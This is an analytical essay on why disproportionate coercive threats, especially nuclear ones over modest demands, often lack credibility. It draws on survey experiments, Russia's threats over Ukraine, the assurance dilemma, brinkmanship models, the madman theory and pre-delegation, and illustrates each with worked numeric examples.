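A modest demand can be a bad reason to use the bomb even if none of these reactions is certain. Suppose other countries' reactions account for 450 of the 500 in C, and only a tenth of them come. C falls to 50 + 45 = 95, which is still more than nine times the gain of 10.

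### The nuclear taboo

Besides fearing how others would respond, a leader may think that using a nuclear weapon is wrong. The *nuclear taboo* is the widely shared expectation that nuclear weapons must not be used, and that anyone who used them would be punished. Nina Tannenwald, who developed the idea, found that American officials acutely felt the public opposition that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her account, that opposition was one of the main reasons Washington did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea, China or North Vietnam.

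T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use" to "taboo". He argues that leaders hold back largely because they expect nuclear use to damage their reputation, and that each decision to hold back strengthens the pattern. A tradition is a weaker restraint than a taboo because a leader who stopped expecting such damage would have little reason to hold back, even though a taboo would still make him feel that he was doing something forbidden.

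Both moral revulsion and fear for one's reputation would rule out destroying a city for a strip of coast, so the two accounts make the same prediction in that case. Their predictions differ when a nuclear strike looks very useful, and experimenters have concentrated on such cases.

In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that Americans became more willing to use a nuclear weapon as its military advantage over a conventional one grew. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino presented a scenario in which the United States could avoid a costly ground invasion of Iran by dropping a nuclear bomb on a densely populated city. According to Smetana and colleagues, more than half of the Americans surveyed preferred the bomb, and almost 60 percent would have approved of the decision.

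People showed more restraint in later experiments. Support for bombing the Iranian city fell when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded participants of the norms against attacking civilians. It also fell when Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells gave participants vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear blast. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Japanese, South Korean and American citizens for a nuclear strike on North Korea, even in retaliation.

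Public aversion to nuclear weapons therefore depends on the alternative and on what people have in mind when they answer. This weakens the claim that a taboo rules out nuclear use whatever the benefits, but it doesn't show that the public would support a nuclear strike over a trivial demand. In the 2017 scenario, G was large because the bomb spared American soldiers a bloody invasion. A threatener demanding a small concession could not give its citizens that justification.

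### When officials know what the public wants

To find out whether leaders would ignore the public on a question this serious, Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 sitting members of the British parliament and 406 British and 420 American government employees in policy roles between October 2024 and January 2025. Each participant imagined being the national security adviser and read a series of secret memos about invented crises.

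In one crisis, the president or prime minister had warned Iran that using chemical weapons would bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran then attacked bases in the Middle East with nerve agents and killed at least 4,700 American or British troops. The adviser could recommend conventional missiles or nuclear ones, which would do more collateral damage but had a better chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed it. A third of the government employees read nothing about public opinion, and their answers generally fell in between.

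In another hypothetical crisis, Pakistan had dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian forces in Kashmir despite a warning of nuclear retaliation. Participants judged whether India's prime minister would want to respond in kind, and this time the poll described Indian opinion.

| Share answering "likely" (public opposed → public in favour) | American officials | British officials | British parliamentarians |
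|---|---|---|---|
| Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Expected their own leader to want one | 48% → 67% | 37% → 59% | 23% → 36% |
| Expected India to want nuclear retaliation | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

Only 103 parliamentarians took part, and their two differences over Iran were not statistically significant, though the other differences were. In another scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons and killed tens of thousands of people, public opinion mattered less and had a significant effect only on the British officials.

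The answers about India bear most directly on credibility. Participants judging another country's threat put p higher when that country's public wanted a strike. This makes sense because a hawkish public will punish a leader for backing down, which makes A larger, and will not punish him for striking, which makes the domestic part of C smaller. Both changes help the threatener. A public that opposes the strike has the opposite effects.

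The experiment has limits. Participants were answering a questionnaire with no lives at stake, and the government employees, recruited online, were not the people who advise presidents in a crisis. The threats were also meant to deter terrible attacks, which had then happened. Even so, when the public was opposed, only about a third of the American officials and a smaller share of the British ones were likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran. They would probably be no more willing to advise one over a strip of coast.

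### Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine offers some evidence outside the laboratory, because Moscow has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons while relying on trade with governments that oppose their use. Smetana and colleagues suggest that observers may think non-democratic governments don't respond to public opinion at home. If so, the credibility of Russia's threats should depend more on foreign reactions than on domestic ones.

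The earliest threats were mostly deterrent. On 24 February 2022, as his troops invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert. He evidently meant to keep Western armies out of the war, and they stayed out. But President Biden had already said in December 2021 that he was not considering sending American troops to Ukraine, so the threats cannot be the only reason.

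Putin's threats of September 2022 mixed deterrence with compellence. Just after Ukraine routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region, he called up reservists, promised to defend Russia's territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia, including land his army did not hold. He told Kyiv to cease fire and said the status of the provinces was not open to discussion. Keeping Ukraine from attacking land it had not yet tried to retake would be deterrence, while making it halt its current offensive and accept the loss of four provinces would be compellence.

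Russia's attempt at compellence failed. Ukrainian troops entered the town of Lyman, in one of the four provinces, the day after the annexation ceremony, and they recovered the city of Kherson in November. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon either time, nor when Ukrainian forces crossed into its own Kursk region in August 2024. That November, the United States let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Putin loosened the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine, and Russia then struck the city of Dnipro with a new missile carrying conventional warheads.

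Threats about Western weapons are harder to classify. A warning not to send a new kind of missile is deterrent, while a demand to stop sending one already arriving is compellent. Western governments delayed some weapons for months, partly because they feared escalation, and then supplied many of them. So the threats may have gained Russia time even where they didn't stop the deliveries.

China and India kept buying Russian oil, but in the autumn of 2022 both made clear that they disapproved of Russia's nuclear threats. In October India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In November Xi Jinping, meeting the German chancellor in Beijing, called on the world to oppose both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the G20, of which Russia is a member, declared both inadmissible. None of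 these statements mentioned a penalty, but Russia had lost much of its trade with the West and badly needed China and India, so it had reason to take even a vague warning seriously.

Pressure from China and India may have helped keep Russia from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but Russia's restraint has other possible explanations. The United States had warned Russia, privately and publicly, of catastrophic consequences. A battlefield nuclear weapon might have achieved little against dispersed Ukrainian troops, and Putin may never have intended to use one. Each of these explanations would account for the same behaviour, and only Russian records could show how much each mattered.

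The case is also a weak test of what other states' disapproval can prevent, because Russia's setbacks never threatened its survival as a state. Losing Kherson was humiliating, but Russia could absorb the loss and fight on. Downes and Glaser judge that the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine is significant. If Putin had faced the collapse of his army or his own fall from power, he would have weighed the same disapproval from China and India against a much larger G.

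## Why strength can make giving in look more dangerous

A government can believe a threat and still refuse a small demand, because it may fear further demands or doubt that giving in will keep it safe. A stronger threatener gives it more reason for both worries. This may help explain why strong states' threats so often fail. According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time.

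Those rates don't prove that strength causes threats to fail. Weak states that are inclined to give in may do so before anyone threatens them, which would leave mostly stubborn targets in the record. But strength could still cause some of the failures, for several reasons.

### What the threatener might ask for next

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) adds reputation to a standard model of crisis bargaining. A target that gives in shows that it yields to threats, which may bring further demands. The threatener can make up for this damage to the target's reputation by asking for less or by offering something in return. If it compensates enough, even a target that cares a great deal about its reputation will concede. Sechser argues that military strength makes a threatener more likely to underestimate the damage and compensate too little.

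Take the strip of coast again, which the target would lose 10 by giving up. Suppose that conceding also creates a 50 percent chance of three further demands, each costing another 10, and that refusing now would prevent them. The real price of conceding is then

**10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25.**

Suppose the threatener would do 40 units of harm by punishing a refusal, and the target thinks there is an even chance that it would. The target's expected loss from refusing is then 20. It would concede if it counted only the loss of the coast, but it refuses because conceding would bring a total loss of 25.

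The threatener could still get the coast by paying the target more than 5 for it. It could also ask for a shorter strip, but the target expects to lose 15 to later demands however small the first concession is, so the strip would have to be worth less than 5 to the target. The threatener would have to cut its demand by more than half.

A threatener that doesn't plan to make more demands can easily miss this. If it puts the chance of further demands at 10 percent, it thinks the target's loss from conceding is 13 and sees no need to offer anything. The target can't know the threatener's plans, but it can see that a strong state could easily make further demands. In the bargaining chapter that describes Stalin's talks with Finland, Sechser adds that powerful threateners are tempted to make larger and riskier demands. When they expect a target to stand firm, they ask for less, so coercion may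 succeed more often against targets with a reputation for stubbornness.

Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, a new border north of Leningrad, and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. He softened his terms more than once, but he was sure the Finns would not dare to fight and passed up several chances to accept their counteroffers. The Finns had reason to wonder whether more demands would follow. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer, so a limited demand for bases could be a first step toward annexation. Finland fought, lost territory and stayed independent, but the comparison can't show that fighting saved it, because it was also harder to conquer than the Baltic states.

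*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect future challenges. According to a summary in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), targets were more likely to resist a threatener that was close by, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. Sanctions seem to have a similar problem. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* argues that a government expecting frequent disputes with another state is more willing to try sanctions against it, but that a target with the same expectation concedes less.

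A target may still do better to give in. The usual argument against appeasement is that fighting one challenger deters others, much as a chain store might fight its first local rival at a loss to frighten off the rest. The political scientist Daniel Treisman showed in 2004 that this argument fails when a state has several rivals and limited resources, because a fight over something minor can use up what it needs to deter the others.

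In the coast example, suppose that being attacked would also weaken the target's army, raising by 20 percentage points the chance that another neighbour seizes a province worth 100. The harm from punishment rises from 40 to 60 and the average loss from refusing rises from 20 to 30, so conceding the coast, a loss of 25, is now the better choice. Britain faced a similar problem around 1900. It gave way to the United States over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border, and brought warships closer to home as Germany built a rival fleet.

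### Whether complying brings safety

Cebul and his co-authors think a target may refuse for a simpler reason than reputation. The target may expect the threatener to make intolerable demands whether or not it gives in. Refusing then deters nobody, but conceding doesn't make the target any safer, so it might as well keep what it has for as long as it can. In the earlier notation, Sechser's target refuses because D is larger than it looks, while theirs refuses because q, the chance of punishment after complying, is close to p, the chance of punishment after refusing.

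Pauly calls the threatener's side of this problem the *assurance dilemma*: the steps it takes to make its threat more believable also make it harder to believe that it will spare a target that complies. He first set out the theory in the article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Scholars had often assumed that assurance was automatic, because punishing a target burdens the threatener, which should have no reason to go ahead once it has what it wanted.

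That assumption is reasonable when punishing would badly hurt the threatener. If it would lose 500 and gain 10 by destroying a city, it has no more reason to attack after a concession than after a refusal. But a strong army reduces the losses from attacking, and hatred of the target raises the gain, whether or not the target has complied. So a threatener that becomes more willing to carry out its threat may also become more willing to attack even if the target gives in.

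Cebul and colleagues tested part of this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 American adults. Each respondent imagined advising the United States government during a crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that Washington recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the story took this to mean harassment of American forces in the East China Sea.

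The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effect of each detail.

| | China militarily superior | China kept its agreement with Vietnam |
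|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would act if the United States refused (0–4) | +0.40 | no clear effect |
| Belief that China would hold back if the United States conceded (0–4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

In this experiment, military superiority made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, as the theory predicts. Giving in therefore looked more dangerous, but the effect on the threat was about twice as large, and on balance respondents became less willing to resist. A record of restraint did not weaken China's threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

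Cebul and colleagues suspect that strength would backfire if the target already believed the threat, but their experiment did not test this. Their typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to follow through, which left plenty of room for p to rise. If p starts at 95 percent, more strength can add at most five percentage points to it, while q might climb from 10 percent to 50. The target in the experiment was also the world's leading military power, and China threatened harassment over islands that Japan controls. A small state facing a threat of catastrophe might weigh strength differently.

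A strong state can try to build the kind of record that helped China in the story. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then used treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. But he annexed Alsace-Lorraine after defeating France, and the French continued to resent it.

### Why threateners punish targets that comply

A threatener may mean its promise and still be unable to keep it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, brings together the book's cases of attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up or limit nuclear weapons programmes.

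Sometimes a threatener attaches several demands to the same punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, South African leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have barred them from having nuclear weapons, partly because they expected sanctions to continue until they also abandoned apartheid. A threatener can reduce this fear by tying each demand to a separate punishment. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

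Other governments or politicians may also punish the target independently. Iran had to worry about Congress and an Israeli air strike as well as Obama. It accepted the agreement after legislation had limited Congress's role in lifting sanctions and Israel had decided not to attack alone for the time being.

A concession can also reveal something that leads to more punishment. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in the 1990s show him and his advisers trying to admit only what they thought inspectors already knew about their weapons. He stopped making concessions once he concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In 2003 American and British officials privately showed Libya how much they had learned by penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so Muammar Qaddafi had less to lose by confessing. Pauly infers that both leaders worried less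 about looking weak than about giving their enemies new reasons to punish them, which is evidence against reputation as the main explanation.

These cases show that assurance mattered to some governments, but it is hard to say how much because other things changed at the same time. The invasion of Iraq, for instance, had given Qaddafi a strong reason to explore a deal. The demands were also large, since a nuclear programme might one day protect a government from overthrow. Qaddafi gave up his programme, and in 2011 the United States and its allies helped rebels overthrow him. Iran still made its agreement four years later, so one broken assurance did not make every later one worthless.

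Pauly's account of the Pacific War shows how demands can grow while a target is giving in. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, the Japanese ambassador offered substantial concessions on 28 August. President Roosevelt added two conditions in September, and the Americans presented ten more demands on 26 November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war with a country they knew was much stronger. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a decision by such a militaristic government.

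The WannaCry computer virus is the clearest example of a small demand with almost no assurance that paying would work. In May 2017 criminals linked to North Korea used it to lock the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries, and asked for between $300 and $600 to unlock them. After a week only about 300 victims had paid. Many doubted that paying would recover their files, and they were right. Some victims presumably had backups or nothing worth $300 on the machine, so distrust can't explain every refusal.

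### The reckless threatener's problem

Even a small chance that the threatener is reckless may make a target concede, but only if the target believes a reckless threatener would stop once it got what it wanted.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the threatener will destroy a city if it refuses. With the harm at 10,000, that is an expected loss of 100, and giving up a coast worth 10 looks like an easy choice. However, a leader unstable enough to destroy a city over a strip of coast might destroy it after getting the coast. If the target puts that chance at 0.95 percent, conceding is worth only

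**(0.01 − 0.0095) × 10,000 = 5.**

The target would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so it should refuse even though it takes the danger seriously.

The threatened side would be better off conceding if that removed more than a tenth of the danger. This is a low standard, and a violent leader who has always left compliant neighbours alone could probably meet it. A leader who has cultivated a reputation for unpredictable violence would find it much harder, because he has taught others that his behaviour doesn't depend on theirs.

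### When force is too cheap to prove anything

Strength may also make a threat a weaker sign of resolve. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats* that the United States struggles to coerce weak states because it has so reduced the sacrifices that using force requires. Sechser's review in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* lists how it has done this. The country relies on volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and precision bombing, shares the burden with allies, and borrows to pay for its wars instead of raising taxes. A president who risks little by making a threat may make one over something he barely cares about.

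Suppose one president values winning a dispute at 200 and another values it at only 5. If making a threat means risking a war with losses of 50 for the president's own side, only the first will make it, and the target learns that it faces someone determined. If the threat means a few drone strikes with losses of 1, both will make it, and the target learns nothing about the president's determination. It expects the strikes but has no reason to expect anything worse, so it may decide to endure them rather than give in.

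Chamberlain's evidence is that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War (about six of eleven cases) and 25 percent afterwards (about two of eight). Sechser points out that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. By his test, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953 Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear attack to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that the message ever reached Chinese officials.
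- In 1970 an American fleet moved into the eastern Mediterranean during Syria's invasion of Jordan. It was there to deter the Soviet Union, and Syria's tanks stopped because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance.
- In December 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam then signed a peace agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. Washington also had to carry out this threat, so it had already failed as coercion.

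Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, and the difference that Chamberlain set out to explain almost disappears.

Sechser also objects to Chamberlain's logic. If force were cheap for the United States, nobody would have reason to doubt that it would use force and keep using it. But in Chamberlain's own case studies, Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi expected the Americans to drop some bombs and leave. Sechser concludes that American force was "not cheap enough". Bombing was cheap, but the long ground campaign that might have broken either leader's resistance was very expensive. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi could easily tell that the United States was unwilling to fight such a campaign.

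Chamberlain's cheap-threats argument concerns what a target can learn from hearing a threat, while the disproportion problem concerns whether the threatener would act after a refusal. The two are therefore compatible, even though the first says threats fail because using force requires too little sacrifice and the second says they fail because it requires too much.

Both can affect the same dispute. Suppose a superpower could bomb the target, losing 1 itself and doing 8 of harm, or invade, losing 500 and doing 1,000 of harm. It would gain 20 by invading. The target believes the superpower would bomb, but would rather lose 8 than give up a coast worth 10. It would concede to avoid an invasion, but doesn't believe the superpower would accept a loss of 500 for a gain of 20. So it refuses, having judged both options correctly. Superpowers don't always have an option like the earlier limited strike,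 particularly against a government that can hide its forces and doesn't mind losing some of them.

### Threats that make the target more stubborn

So far we have assumed that the threat doesn't change how the target feels about the coast. But people often mind making a concession more under threat than they would if they made it freely. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021) use the term *provocation* for cases where threats or force make a target more determined to resist.

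Many historical cases look like provocation, but they are hard to interpret. A government that resists after an attack may have cared more about the issue all along, learned something from the attack about its enemy's character or strength, or been unwilling to let earlier losses go to waste. *Coercion and Provocation* used survey experiments designed to separate provocation from these explanations. It found strong evidence that provocation exists, and weaker evidence that concern for honour, vengeance and reputation causes it. According to Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, an act is more likely to provoke if the target feels it as a challenge to its honour.

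The "ultimatum game", which economists use to study bargaining, supports the same conclusion. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but Sechser notes that people are quite willing to reject offers they consider unfair. They lose only a little money by doing so, and survey respondents lose nothing by being defiant, whereas a government might lose a city. These experiments are therefore good evidence that threats can make people more resistant, but much weaker evidence that anger would outweigh a serious fear of catastrophe.

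A target that doubts a threat expects to lose less by refusing, so less anger is needed to make it refuse. If it expects to lose 20 by refusing and 10 by conceding, an insult that adds 12 to the loss from conceding is enough. Making the demand smaller may not help, because a government can be humiliated by handing over even an uninhabited rock.

Provoking the target might sometimes help a threatener that means what it says. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, model a crisis in which threats harden the target, and find that this can make signals of resolve more credible. A bluffer has more to fear from angering the target, which is then more likely to refuse and leave the bluffer to fight or back down. Provocation may therefore discourage bluffs, much as audience costs can. The same threat then raises both p and D, and whether it succeeds may depend on which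 rises more.

A threatener can spare the target some humiliation by making its demand in private, so that no one else knows the target gave in to a threat. But a leader who threatens in private can also back down without his own public punishing him, because it never heard the threat.

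## Attempts to make a disproportionate threat believable

A leader who threatens to destroy a city over a strip of coast could stake his reputation on doing it, but few leaders could stake enough to be believed, and even fewer would want to. Strategists have therefore looked for other ways to make such a threat believable. A leader can threaten a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster, start with something smaller, seem mad, or hand the decision to a subordinate or a machine.

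### Threatening a chance of disaster

Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds. If threats never failed, none would be too large, because none would have to be carried out. But the target may misunderstand the threat, be unable to comply, or care more about what is being demanded than the threatener supposed. Schelling's solution was to threaten a chance of punishment rather than certain punishment.

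In the earlier example, a leader who had bound himself to destroy the city had to be more than 98 percent sure that the target would give in. Suppose he binds himself instead to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The target would still expect to lose 100 by refusing, ten times what the coast is worth to it. But a refusal would now lose the threatener 4.9 on average instead of 490. With s again standing for the chance that the target concedes, the threat pays if

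**10 × s > 4.9 × (1 − s),**

so he needs to be only 33 percent sure.

A leader can threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster, but the target has to believe the risk is real. If he merely says he *might* attack, the choice is still his, and the target can work out what he will choose. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" therefore needs a source of danger outside the threatener's control, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a local fight that grows. *Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising a shared risk of this sort. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. A climber on it may slip despite his best efforts, and if he does, he will drag down the climber roped to him.

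To compel someone this way, the threatener has to create the danger before the target has done anything. If a man threatens to capsize a boat unless his companion rows, the companion won't believe him, but may well start rowing if the man begins to rock the boat.

### How much risk is worth running

The boat may also capsize before the companion reaches the oars, which limits how hard it makes sense to rock it. Suppose the threatener creates danger in rounds, each with the same chance, r, of destroying the city. It has to go through one round to show it is serious. The target can then hand over the coast, or sit through another round and hope the threatener gives up. Even if the target is sure the threatener would give up after one more round, it should concede when the expected loss from that round, r × 10,000, is greater than the coast's value of 10, or when r is above 0.1 percent.

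The threatener expects to win the coast after the first round if nothing goes wrong, and to lose 500 if something does. Running the risk is worthwhile if

**(1 − r) × 10 > r × 500,**

which means r must be below about 2 percent. Any risk between 0.1 and 2 percent would therefore move the target and still be worth running. Schelling's analysis favours the bottom of this range, because once a risk is frightening enough, more of it only adds danger. If the target turned out to be stubborn and sat through five rounds at 0.2 percent each, the threatener's expected loss would be about 5, half the value of the coast. At 1 percent each, it would be about 25.

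The range is wide because the disaster is much worse for the target, which would lose 1,000 times the value of the coast, than for the threatener, which would lose 50 times its value. If the target could destroy a city in return, raising C to 10,000, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1 percent and the range would close. Each side would then tolerate almost the same risk, and neither could count on the other to give way first.

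These numbers also hold only if the threatener knows how much danger it is creating. On Schelling's slope, the ground is uneven, so neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell how much riskier the next step will be. A threatener that means to run a 0.5 percent risk but runs 5 percent faces an expected loss of 25 for a prize of 10. Smaller demands need finer control over the risk. If the coast were worth only 1 to each side, the useful range would run from 0.01 to 0.2 percent.

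### Powell's models

The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of brinkmanship. In the basic version, two sides take turns raising the risk of disaster until one gives in or the disaster happens. A side's *resolve* is the greatest risk it would run to avoid giving in. In the example, the threatener's resolve is 2 percent and the target's is 0.1 percent. Neither side knows the other's resolve, so each has to guess how much more risk the other will accept.

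The standard models leave almost no role for armies. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) thought this was mostly because of the models' assumptions, since leaders in real crises seemed to face a trade-off between power and risk. A larger force is more likely to win a limited fight, but using it makes the fight more likely to escalate out of control. He therefore let the threatener choose how much force to use. In his model, the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve, the less force the threatener uses. It can expect to lose a contest over who will run more risk, so it avoids starting a dangerous one.

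This matters for modest demands because a state that wants little should be willing to risk little. If the coast were worth 1 to the threatener but still 10 to the target, the threatener would tolerate a risk of only 0.2 percent, which would put little pressure on the target. Powell's result suggests that such a threatener would hold back much of its strength.

### Someone still has to choose

Powell had earlier argued that if leaders control their weapons and would be mad to start a nuclear war, the threat that leaves something to chance depends on somebody acting irrationally. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott agree that accidents do not take the decision away from leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and several false missile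 warnings came in. Kennedy and Khrushchev still had to decide how to respond to each of these events.

Pauly and McDermott argue that the chance comes largely from the people making those decisions. A humiliated or furious leader may make a choice that a calm one would not, and neither side can predict the other's temper, or even its own. So p can be above zero even when nobody has lost control of a weapon and a calm calculation would rule out using one.

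Their theory covers crises between two nuclear powers, where each side has to fear the other's reaction and either can start the disaster. Brinkmanship is harder to explain when the target cannot hit back, because the threatener then has no reason to hurry and won't mistake a false alarm for an attack. If its weapon destroys the city, someone on its own side will have fired it. The target will ask why that person would do so, and will again compare G + A with C.

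The threatener could deliberately create a risk that the threatened harm will happen by chance. Schelling imagined a small nuclear power sending one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a warhead with a random trigger. But everybody would see that the small power had chosen to send the missiles, so other governments would blame it for an explosion as they would for a deliberate attack, and might punish it for the flights alone. A defenceless target makes such a risk less dangerous for the threatener, but it also removes most of the processes that could create the risk without anyone choosing it.

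A threat can be believable when the threatener does not fully control what happens next. The target may have a nuclear ally, as North Vietnam did, or the threatener may have unruly forces of its own. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged the British at Fort William Henry with the help of warriors from many Native American nations, who had come for plunder. He warned the garrison that once his cannon opened fire he might be unable to restrain them. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. Warriors who felt cheated of their plunder attacked the retreating column and inflicted dozens of casualties. Montcalm's limited control over his allies made his warning believable, but it also led him to break his promise.

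It is unclear how often governments use brinkmanship on purpose. *Standoffs* reports that nuclear states do not manipulate risk in the way strategists of the 1960s expected. A contributor to a roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, wrote that Schelling's idea survived after the Cold War because it was already on syllabuses, not because people really believed it. Pauly and McDermott reply that sceptics focus on the wrong thing, since chance can enter a crisis even when leaders try hard to keep control.

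### Taking smaller steps

A threatener can also make the punishment smaller. The limited strike on a naval base worked in the earlier example because C fell below G. If no single strike can hurt the target enough while keeping C below G, the threatener might inflict harm in instalments until the target gives in.

Suppose the threatener could destroy the city in 1,000 equal steps, each of which would harm the target by 10 and the threatener by 0.5. After 20 steps, the threatener would have lost 10, which is what the coast is worth to it, and the target would have lost 200. A target that expected all 20 steps should concede at once. After each refusal, the threatener would lose 0.5 by taking another step and might win 10, so it would have reason to continue if the step had more than a 5 percent chance of bringing a concession.

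Shelling or a blockade might be divided up like this, although a slow campaign gives the target time to adapt and find help. Nuclear weapons are much harder to use in small steps. A government that exploded one over empty sea as a warning would barely harm the target, but it would still have broken the nuclear taboo. If it then lost 200 through sanctions and broken alliances, it would have given up 20 times the value of the coast to make a demonstration. Schelling noted that lowering the probability of a punishment reduces both sides' expected losses in proportion, whereas lowering its size may not.

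The demonstration would still have to convince the target that the city was next. Even if the 200 already lost counted towards the original 500, destroying the city would lose the threatener another 300 to gain 10. A target that expected the threatener to weigh these losses against the gain would keep refusing. But it might instead conclude that a government willing to lose 200 over a strip of coast was not weighing them. The explosion would then work by making the threatener look reckless, and a reckless threatener is also hard to trust after a concession.

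A small step by one nuclear power against another carries the risk of larger ones that neither side may be able to prevent. Pauly and McDermott quote a letter that Kennedy wrote to NATO's supreme commander in October 1961, during the Berlin crisis. In it, he discussed possible "selective nuclear attacks" meant mainly to demonstrate will, and accepted that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use. Pauly and McDermott doubt that leaders could stop after a first nuclear strike, because anger and the desire for revenge would drive them to continue. The Heritage Foundation (2025), an American conservative think tank, notes that many Cold War leaders on both sides came to prefer conventional means because they thought any limited nuclear use might trigger a catastrophic exchange.

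Threats that stay below the nuclear threshold avoid some of these difficulties. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed target by threatening limited conventional action, if that action would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect. A threatener with such an option usually doesn't need to threaten a catastrophe to win something small. However, *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a recent formal model, treats even a conventional war between nuclear powers as carrying some danger of accidental escalation.

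### Seeming mad

A leader who cannot change what he would lose by attacking can try to persuade the target that he doesn't care about the loss. Nixon called this the "madman theory". According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Nixon told Henry Kissinger to shake his head in front of the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was out of control.

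Nixon ordered the nuclear alert of October 1969 to make his threats more believable. In Pauly and McDermott's account, untrained crews loaded the B-52s at one base, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that a classified report called the operation unsafe. Nixon was only pretending to run a risk, but the alert created a real one. These mishaps could hardly have frightened the Soviet Union, which didn't know about them.

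The North Vietnamese thought Nixon was calculating and only pretending to be unpredictable. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to their chief negotiator, later said that Nixon could not have a big stick because he was steadily withdrawing American troops, which made the stick "smaller and smaller". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, took the act as a sign that Nixon was not a strong leader. Pauly and McDermott add that Nixon drank heavily and probably had less control over himself than he or the North Vietnamese believed.

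Convincing the target might not have been enough either, since a leader who seems mad in general raises q along with p. In a 2019 article, the political scientist Roseanne McManus argued that a reputation for madness is most useful when opponents think a leader has extreme preferences about one particular dispute but otherwise behaves normally. Her later statistical study found that a general reputation for madness weakens deterrence and helps in crises only under certain conditions.

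A narrow obsession seems likely to work better in terms of p and q. A leader obsessed with the coast gains enormously from punishing a refusal and has much less reason to attack once he has the coast, so p is high and q stays low. But an obsession is hard to fake, because people commit money and lives to their obsessions, and Nixon was visibly committing less to Vietnam. A modest demand makes the pretence even harder, because the target will wonder why anyone so obsessed with the coast did without it until now.

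### Handing the decision to others

A leader can also make a threat more believable by giving the weapons to people who are more likely to use them, rather than by changing his own reputation. Governments can authorise commanders in the field to launch without asking, which is called pre-delegation. A commander under attack may not be thinking about sanctions or the next election, as a leader might.

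Subordinates sometimes ignore their leaders' wishes. In September 1944 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, told Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and in October only 6 percent of his bombs fell on oil targets. But a commander this independent might also attack against the leader's wishes, even after the target has complied. The target has no more reason to fear an obedient commander than to fear his government.

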